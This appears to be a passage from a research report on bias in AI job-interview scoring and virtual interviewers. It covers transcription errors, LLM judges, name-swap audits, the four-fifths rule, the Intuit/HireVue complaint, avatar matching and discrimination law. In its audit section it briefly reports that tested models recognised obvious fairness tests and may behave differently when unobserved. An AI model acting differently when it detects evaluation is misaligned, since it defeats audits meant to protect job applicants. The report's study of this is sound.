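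The researchers then trained scoring models on the different transcripts. They tested whether the models' scores matched the original ratings equally well in each group, and whether the gaps in scores between groups changed when a model did the scoring. Neither test showed any meaningful bias from the transcription errors, probably because a score depends on hundreds of words, so ten extra mistakes leave most of an answer intact.

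That explanation fails when there are many errors. New England Biz Law Update (2025) describes a legal complaint citing research in which speech recognition performed "ten times worse" for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, getting about every other word wrong. Hickman and colleagues didn't compare deaf and hearing candidates, so their result can't be assumed to hold for deaf candidates. A group average is also a poor guide to what happens to individuals with strong accents, such as the applicants who told Sakib and colleagues that hiring software had garbled their answers.

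### Faces and voices

Some software also scores how candidates look and sound. This gives it more information, including clues to the candidate's demographic group. *FairSSL* (2025) summarises a 2021 study of automated video interviews by Booth and colleagues, in which combining several types of data made predictions slightly more accurate and less fair.

Some traits are easier to recognise from a voice than others. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the best of the three models recognised the speaker's gender in 98.3% of recordings but the accent in only 25%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. People are much better at recognising accents. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark for language models that judge job candidates, cites research in which people identified regional accents with over 80% accuracy, even from brief speech.

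A model's output may still vary with an accent it can't identify. *VIBE* (2026) tested eight audio models on five open-ended tasks, using recordings of non-native English speakers. Every model's answers varied significantly with the speaker's accent on at least one task. On an index where lower scores mean less bias, one model scored 27 on one task, while most scores were below 5. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, although *VIBE* did not test interview scoring.

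The best-known dispute over facial analysis concerned HireVue, a Utah company that began using AI to screen interviews in 2013. Its software analysed facial movements, tone of voice and vocabulary, and produced an "employability" score for ranking candidates. In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, alleging among other things that the software was biased by gender, race, sexual orientation and "neurological differences".

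HireVue dropped facial analysis from new assessments in early 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. Kevin Parker, then its chief executive, said the analysis "wasn't worth the concern", but the company maintained that it had caused no bias, so the dispute over bias remained unresolved.

Some other hiring tests still use faces. In October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate the vendor Criteria over Emotify, a test in which candidates match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. Emotify tests how well candidates read other people's faces, so it raises a different problem from software that scores candidates' own faces.

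### Learning from past ratings

Developers usually train scoring software on earlier interviews that people have rated, so it can learn the raters' biases. This can happen even if the software isn't given candidates' demographics, because some wording and habits of speech are more common in one group than in another.

Developers still have a reason to use human ratings. *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, from SIOP, the American society for workplace psychologists, describes software that infers personality from interviews. The study found some evidence that the scores were valid when the software learned from observers' ratings of candidates rather than from candidates' descriptions of themselves, but it advised employers to be cautious because the findings were mixed.

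Training on human ratings doesn't always produce large score gaps between groups. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, no group's average score was more than 0.14 SD below the comparison group's. The scores were also fairly stable, correlating at .72 between a first and a second test. But similar averages are fair only if the groups answered about equally well.

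### Language models as judges

Instead of training a model, an employer can ask a general-purpose language model to rate a transcript. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) did this with real AVI recordings from 99 job seekers in India and 95 in the UK and Ireland. They replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate each transcript from 1 to 5.

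Both models scored the Indian candidates lower than the UK ones on hireability, general impression and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK transcripts. Gaps of 0.44 points for hireability and 0.83 for storytelling remained after adjustment for features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and hedging words like "maybe".

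The models also gave lower scores to transcripts with longer sentences. Rao and colleagues point out that this could hurt people used to formal Indian English. Speech has no full stops, so the length of a candidate's sentences depends partly on where the transcription software puts them. Its punctuation could therefore affect the score even if it gets every word right.

These gaps don't show that the models treated equally good answers differently. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to tell stories about. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this difference. To show bias, they would need candidates of similar age and experience, and an independent measure of how good the answers were.

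The researchers also tested whether candidates' names could help explain the gap between the two countries. They gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, which varied by gender, region (northern or southern) and caste (upper or lower), and changed nothing else. Region and caste had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had a small effect on two of the four measures, but this effect disappeared in follow-up comparisons. Hiding names may therefore do little to close the gap, since it appeared when the models weren't given any names.

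A candidate's phrasing is harder to hide. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared parallel emails by native and non-native writers. Both Japanese raters and six language models gave the non-native emails lower scores for fluency, status (roughly, how competent or educated the writer seems) and solidarity (how likeable the writer seems).

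A lower score for fluency may be accurate. The lower scores for status are more worrying, because they suggest that judgments of the language affected judgments of the person. The gaps were generally smaller in the models' scores than in the human raters', especially for solidarity. But the models' scores also differed by the learners' native language, which the human raters' scores did not. An employer who replaced Japanese raters with one of these models might reduce the overall penalty but introduce a new gap between foreign applicants with different native languages.

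### What name tests can and can't detect

Most audits of language models in hiring still use written applications, where researchers can change a name and keep everything else the same. The direction of bias in these tests has shifted over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on résumés, with over 24,000 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. The newer models each showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while the newer models favoured women or neither gender.

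Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Their method did detect differences of known size that they had planted in the data. But if they divided the requests evenly, each model got only about 2,700 in each field, which may be too few to detect gaps of one or two percentage points.

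The models also nearly always recognised the more obvious tests as tests, so they may behave differently when they don't detect one. When they compared several candidates, they favoured the first one listed, an effect as large as any demographic effect in the study. Scoring each interview separately would avoid that problem.

Vendors run similar tests on their own products. Eightfold's *Rethinking interviews* describes testing the company's live AI interviewer with 275 synthetic candidates. Changing the candidates' gender moved the average score from 3.90 to 3.92, and changing their race moved it from 3.90 to 3.93. Eightfold concludes that the system treats candidates fairly.

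The averages can't support that conclusion on their own, because opposite changes could cancel out. Suppose the software gave white candidates an extra half point, and the testers changed as many candidates from white to Black as from Black to white. Half the scores would fall by half a point and half would rise by the same amount, so the average would stay the same. Eightfold would need to report the results for each direction of change. The published test also varied names and other identifiers in profiles, so it didn't measure the effect of real voices or accents.

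### The four-fifths guideline

American regulators start from outcomes. The adverse impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the group that does best. Suppose 100 women and 100 men record answers, and the software passes 30 of the women and 45 of the men:

0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.67

US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a warning sign. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain, the gap must also be statistically significant. Here, 75 of the 200 candidates passed, a rate of 0.375, and the test divides the gap between the groups by its standard error:

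0.15 ÷ √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.19

This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the result meets both conditions. If only 20 women and 20 men had applied and each group's pass rate had stayed the same, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the test statistic would be 0.98, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

A low ratio can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove biased treatment. The group with the low ratio may also not be the one people expect. In the US field experiment, men have a ratio of roughly 0.65 if the quarter of candidates the software scored highest counts as selected.

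The ratio depends on the cut-off as well as the scores. Take the largest gap in the study of competency scores, 0.14 SD, and assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread:

| Higher-scoring group's pass rate | Lower-scoring group's pass rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 16.3% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 3.7% | 0.74 |

The same software can therefore meet the guideline at an employer who interviews half the applicants and fail it at one who interviews a tenth. A vendor can't show that its software will meet the guideline at every employer by giving a single figure for the gap in scores.

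### Passing overall and failing for one job

Combining several jobs can hide a problem too. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 15 of 50 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 155 of 250 (62%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.03 |

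The tool falls well short for the finance job, and the gap is statistically significant. But most Black applicants applied to the warehouse, where nearly everyone has a better chance, so the combined figures look fine. Opposite biases in different jobs can also cancel out, as in an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

Bommasani and colleagues found this with real applicants. The racial disparities that Lichtenberg reported come from their study. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. The candidates played online games instead of recording interviews, but the arithmetic applies to any tool.

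Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% did, and those positions received 15% of the applications from Asian applicants.

The researchers corrected for the number of positions they tested. Without that correction, 17.6% of the positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers could include only applicants who had stated their race, and most had not. They suspect that the true extent of adverse impact is greater.

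The games contained no obvious demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. One possible cause is the training data. For each job, pymetrics built a model from the gameplay of at least 50 current employees, so a model could learn habits common in a mostly white workforce. Bana suspects that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race, but she told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that this was a guess and the team had no causal evidence.

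Relying on one vendor also concentrates rejections on the same people. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, outcomes in an earlier experiment with 108 large American companies were close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test interview software, but it could have the same effect because many large employers share a vendor.

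### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. The complaint cites the research on deaf speech.

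Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) gives D.K.'s side. She had held seasonal jobs at Intuit since 2019, with positive feedback and a bonus every year. In spring 2024, her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager job, which required a video interview on HireVue's platform. Intuit turned her down, and she received feedback to give "concise and direct answers" and "practice active listening".

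The complaint raises two separate problems. Speech recognition may have transcribed her answers incorrectly, and she may have struggled to follow the questions. She had asked for captions written by a person, but according to the complaint, Intuit refused. Many of the questions had no subtitles, as Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* describes.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, HireVue's scoring software can't have lowered D.K.'s result. A person could still have marked her down for how she speaks or relied on a faulty transcript. The complaint about captions wouldn't depend on AI.

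As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

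## Should employers match, standardise or remove the virtual interviewer?

The evidence doesn't justify assigning virtual interviewers by candidates' race or gender. Any benefit of a match looks small and uncertain, and the employer would have to ask or guess each candidate's race and then treat people differently because of it. Showing everyone the same interviewer, or using plain text, avoids both problems. Telling candidates how the employer will score their answers has better experimental support than any choice of virtual interviewer.

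### Matching the interviewer to the candidate

The case for matching is that people trust members of their own group more, even when those members are machines. Lau and colleagues cite trust-game research in which people placed more trust in AI agents that were humanlike and belonged to their own group. In their own interview experiment, however, matching made no clear difference to trust, and its effects after a rejection were mixed.

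Those effects give a rough idea of what an employer could gain. Suppose an employer has four avatars, a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, and its candidates fall into the same four groups. If it assigns avatars at random, a quarter of candidates get a full match, half get a partial match and a quarter get no match. Taking the published averages at face value, rejected candidates would respond like this:

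| Assignment of avatars | Fairness of the rejection (1–5) | Suspicion that ethnicity affected treatment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full match for everyone | 2.92 | 1.82 |
| Random | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| No match for anyone | 2.90 | 2.19 |

The figures for suspicion depend only on racial match. Giving everyone an interviewer of their own race and gender would lower suspicion by about 0.2 points compared with random assignment, and make rejections seem 0.15 points fairer. But giving everyone an interviewer of another race and gender would make rejections seem almost as fair. No employer would adopt that policy on this evidence, which is also too weak to support matching.

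Matching also goes wrong easily. With four avatars, an employer cannot fully match a candidate who is Asian, mixed-race or non-binary, and guessing any other candidate's demographics wrongly creates the mismatch the employer wanted to avoid.

Matching by race could also give one group of candidates better interviewers. Participants in the experiment trusted the two Black avatars more than the two white ones, perhaps because of the particular faces. An employer who matched these avatars to candidates by race would therefore give Black candidates more trusted interviewers than white candidates. Random assignment would spread the difference evenly across both groups.

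### Letting candidates choose

If candidates pick their own interviewer, the employer doesn't have to guess what they want. When Conrad and colleagues offered a hypothetical choice of interviewer, most Black respondents picked a Black one but white respondents split almost evenly, so automatic matching would probably give many people an interviewer they wouldn't have chosen. Neither avatar experiment let participants choose, so neither can show whether choosing makes an interview seem fairer or improves the answers.

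Employers' options should probably include a virtual interviewer with no face. Lau and colleagues mention a study of a bank's chatbot in which participants preferred abstract icons, although those who saw the avatar as female were more willing to use it.

The main risk is that the choice reveals something about the candidate. Rosa may worry that picking a Black interviewer, or avoiding one, will count against her. An employer could reassure her by hiding the choice from recruiters and scoring software, and telling her so. It could also offer the choice to a random half of candidates and check whether they finish the interview more often than the rest.

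### The same interviewer for everyone, or a random one

Using one interviewer fits structured interviewing, since every candidate hears the same questions from the same character. Biswas and colleagues found no clear differences between six avatars, so the choice of face probably matters little on average. If it does matter, though, the same candidates are always disadvantaged. For example, if the interviewer is always a white man, no Black candidate is interviewed by an avatar of their own race.

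Rotating avatars at random removes that pattern, and the employer needs no information about candidates to do it. But applicants for the same job then face slightly different conditions. If one avatar lowered performance, applicants assigned to it would be less likely to make the shortlist. A fixed interviewer with the same flaw would leave the ranking unchanged, as long as it affected everyone equally.

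Rotating avatars does let an employer find out whether such a flaw exists. Neither avatar experiment compared interview scores, but an employer could. With about 1,570 interviews for each of two avatars, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between their average scores. A large employer could therefore rotate avatars during a trial and then settle on one that works well.

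### No face at all

Plain text with no name removes every cue to the interviewer's race and gender, but candidates in Zawacki's experiment felt less social presence with text than with a video. Their scores were no different. According to Biswas and colleagues, a 2023 study by Rizi and Roulin showed that visual feedback benefits both social presence and performance, so the evidence on performance is mixed. Zawacki's video showed a real person, and an avatar might not have the same advantage over text.

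Using only audio partly removes the interviewer's demographic cues, because a voice and a name still suggest a gender. Applicants in the Philippines readily accepted phone interviews with "Anna AI", but they had no avatar option for comparison. Spoken questions also need captions for deaf candidates.

Whether to show the interviewer's face is a separate decision from whether to film the candidate. The US field experiment found a higher completion rate when candidates recorded their answers as audio, but that doesn't show that they prefer a faceless interviewer.

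### Adapting the interviewer to a demographic group

Biswas and colleagues suggest adapting the interviewer's personality and conversational style, as well as its appearance, to the candidate's demographic group, with cues that "acknowledge the user's background". They add that a stronger social presence could backfire with groups who find it eerie.

Under this advice, an employer might make the interviewer warmer for white women, who gave it the lowest ratings for social presence and perception, than for Black men, who gave it the highest. But group averages predict an individual's ratings poorly. If ratings followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a white man would rate the interviewer higher than a Black man in about 31% of randomly chosen pairs. And if a warmer interviewer helps, the employer could use it for everyone.

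To adapt the interview, the employer would need to know each candidate's race and gender before it starts. Asking could make candidates suspect discrimination, and guesses based on a name or face will sometimes be wrong. A remark meant to acknowledge someone's background could also sound like a stereotype.

Treating groups differently would also undermine the standardisation that makes answers comparable. If encouragement helps people give better answers, the group that gets more of it has an unfair advantage. The experiment provides no evidence that the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks, because no participant met an adapted interviewer.

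### Explanations, feedback and a human alternative

Other improvements don't depend on who the interviewer appears to be. In the experiments by Lakhiwal and colleagues, candidates who read what the AI would assess, how and why embellished less than those who got no explanation. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Basch and Melchers, which found that explanations can improve applicants' reactions to AVIs.

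The content of the employer's explanation seems to matter. A promise that the assessor would prevent bias made almost no difference in the experiment by Koch-Bayram and colleagues. Rosa's invitation would be more useful if it told her that software will score a transcript for communication and composure and won't analyse her face or voice, provided this is true.

The interviewer's manner may also help. *How do avatar characteristics affect applicants' interactional justice perceptions* (Min, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presented 465 people with interview scenarios that varied the avatar's appearance, speaking style and how informative its feedback was. A warm, cheerful appearance, an emotionally expressive style and informative feedback improved perceptions of interpersonal justice (respectful treatment) and informational justice (adequate explanation). But the participants didn't have to answer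 the questions or live with the result, so real applicants may react differently. Encouragement shouldn't imply that an answer scored well when it didn't.

Employers could also tell rejected candidates why they were turned down. Nobody in the experiment by Lau and colleagues was given a reason, so the experiment can't show how much one would have helped. Software like that in Rosa's interview already rates each answer, so an employer could tell her that she scored well on composure but gave no concrete example of adaptability. Vague advice can make things worse, as when D.K., who is deaf, was told to "practice active listening".

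Offering a human interviewer would help candidates who can't use the software or don't trust it. When applicants in the Philippines could choose, 22% picked a person. The employer should use the same questions and rubric in both formats, but the two may still not be equivalent. In the US field experiment, recruiters and software ranked the same candidates differently, so a candidate's choice of format could change their chances.

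### Discrimination law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from classifying applicants by race or sex in ways that tend to deprive them of job opportunities. An employer who assigned avatars by race would be openly classifying applicants, and good intentions would not be a defence. A rejected candidate could argue that the assigned interviewer had hurt their performance, though this would be hard to prove if the effects are as small as they seem. Title VII also bans adjusting the scores of employment tests by race or sex, so an employer who found that an avatar disadvantaged one group couldn't add points to that group's scores to compensate.

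European Union directives prohibit treating candidates less favourably because of their race or sex. Matching avatars to candidates by race or sex wouldn't necessarily break this rule, but an employer who did so would have to be ready to show that no group got a worse interview. The directives also prohibit neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. In principle, candidates could therefore challenge the use of a single avatar for everyone if they had evidence that it harmed their group.

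The EU's AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows. An employer therefore can't have software choose an avatar by inferring race from the candidate's face, though the ban doesn't list gender.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets vendors and employers process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. This could help an employer check whether its scoring is fair, but it would be hard to justify using the same rule to choose an interviewer's face that a candidate might like.

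### Notice and consent

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, in force since 2020, applies to employers who use AI to analyse video interviews that they ask candidates for jobs in the state to record. Before the interview, employers must tell candidates about the AI, explain how it works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. They can't use AI to evaluate anyone who refuses. If a candidate asks, they must delete the video within 30 days and tell anyone else with a copy to do the same.

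The Act doesn't require employers to offer another kind of interview to candidates who refuse. It also covers only AI analysis of the video, so it doesn't apply to an employer who uses a virtual interviewer but has people assess the recordings.

Illinois has since added rules on race. Under a 2022 amendment, employers who rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of those who do and don't get one. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has also prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using postcodes as a proxy for race. That would rule out guessing a candidate's race from their address to choose an avatar.

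New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software whose scores or recommendations largely drive hiring decisions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before they use it, and publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. The city's rules don't require employers to offer an alternative process. An avatar that only asks questions doesn't produce a score or recommendation, so the law wouldn't cover it.

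### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to hiring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

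The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from written text. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) describes an interview tool that analyses facial expressions and tone of voice for signs of enthusiasm, confidence or stress. On the Commission's reading, an employer couldn't use that feature on candidates in the EU but could still use software to look for enthusiasm in a transcript. Candidates may welcome the ban, since Lau and colleagues cite research in which candidates found emotion recognition in video interviews unjust.

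The ban also limits how responsive a virtual interviewer can be. An avatar that smiles at everyone raises no problem, but one that looks sympathetic because software has detected nervousness in the candidate's voice probably does. The Act doesn't treat merely detecting a smile as emotion recognition, so an avatar that smiles back might be legal if the software infers nothing about how the candidate feels.

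Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The requirement would apply to a live AI interviewer even if a person scored the answers.

Stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027. They include requirements for human oversight and for telling candidates when such a system helps to make decisions about them. The draft guidelines treat software that materially influences who advances as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). Scoring software would usually qualify, while an avatar that reads out fixed questions might not. Angene expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

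An interview system already on the market before the December 2027 deadline is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.
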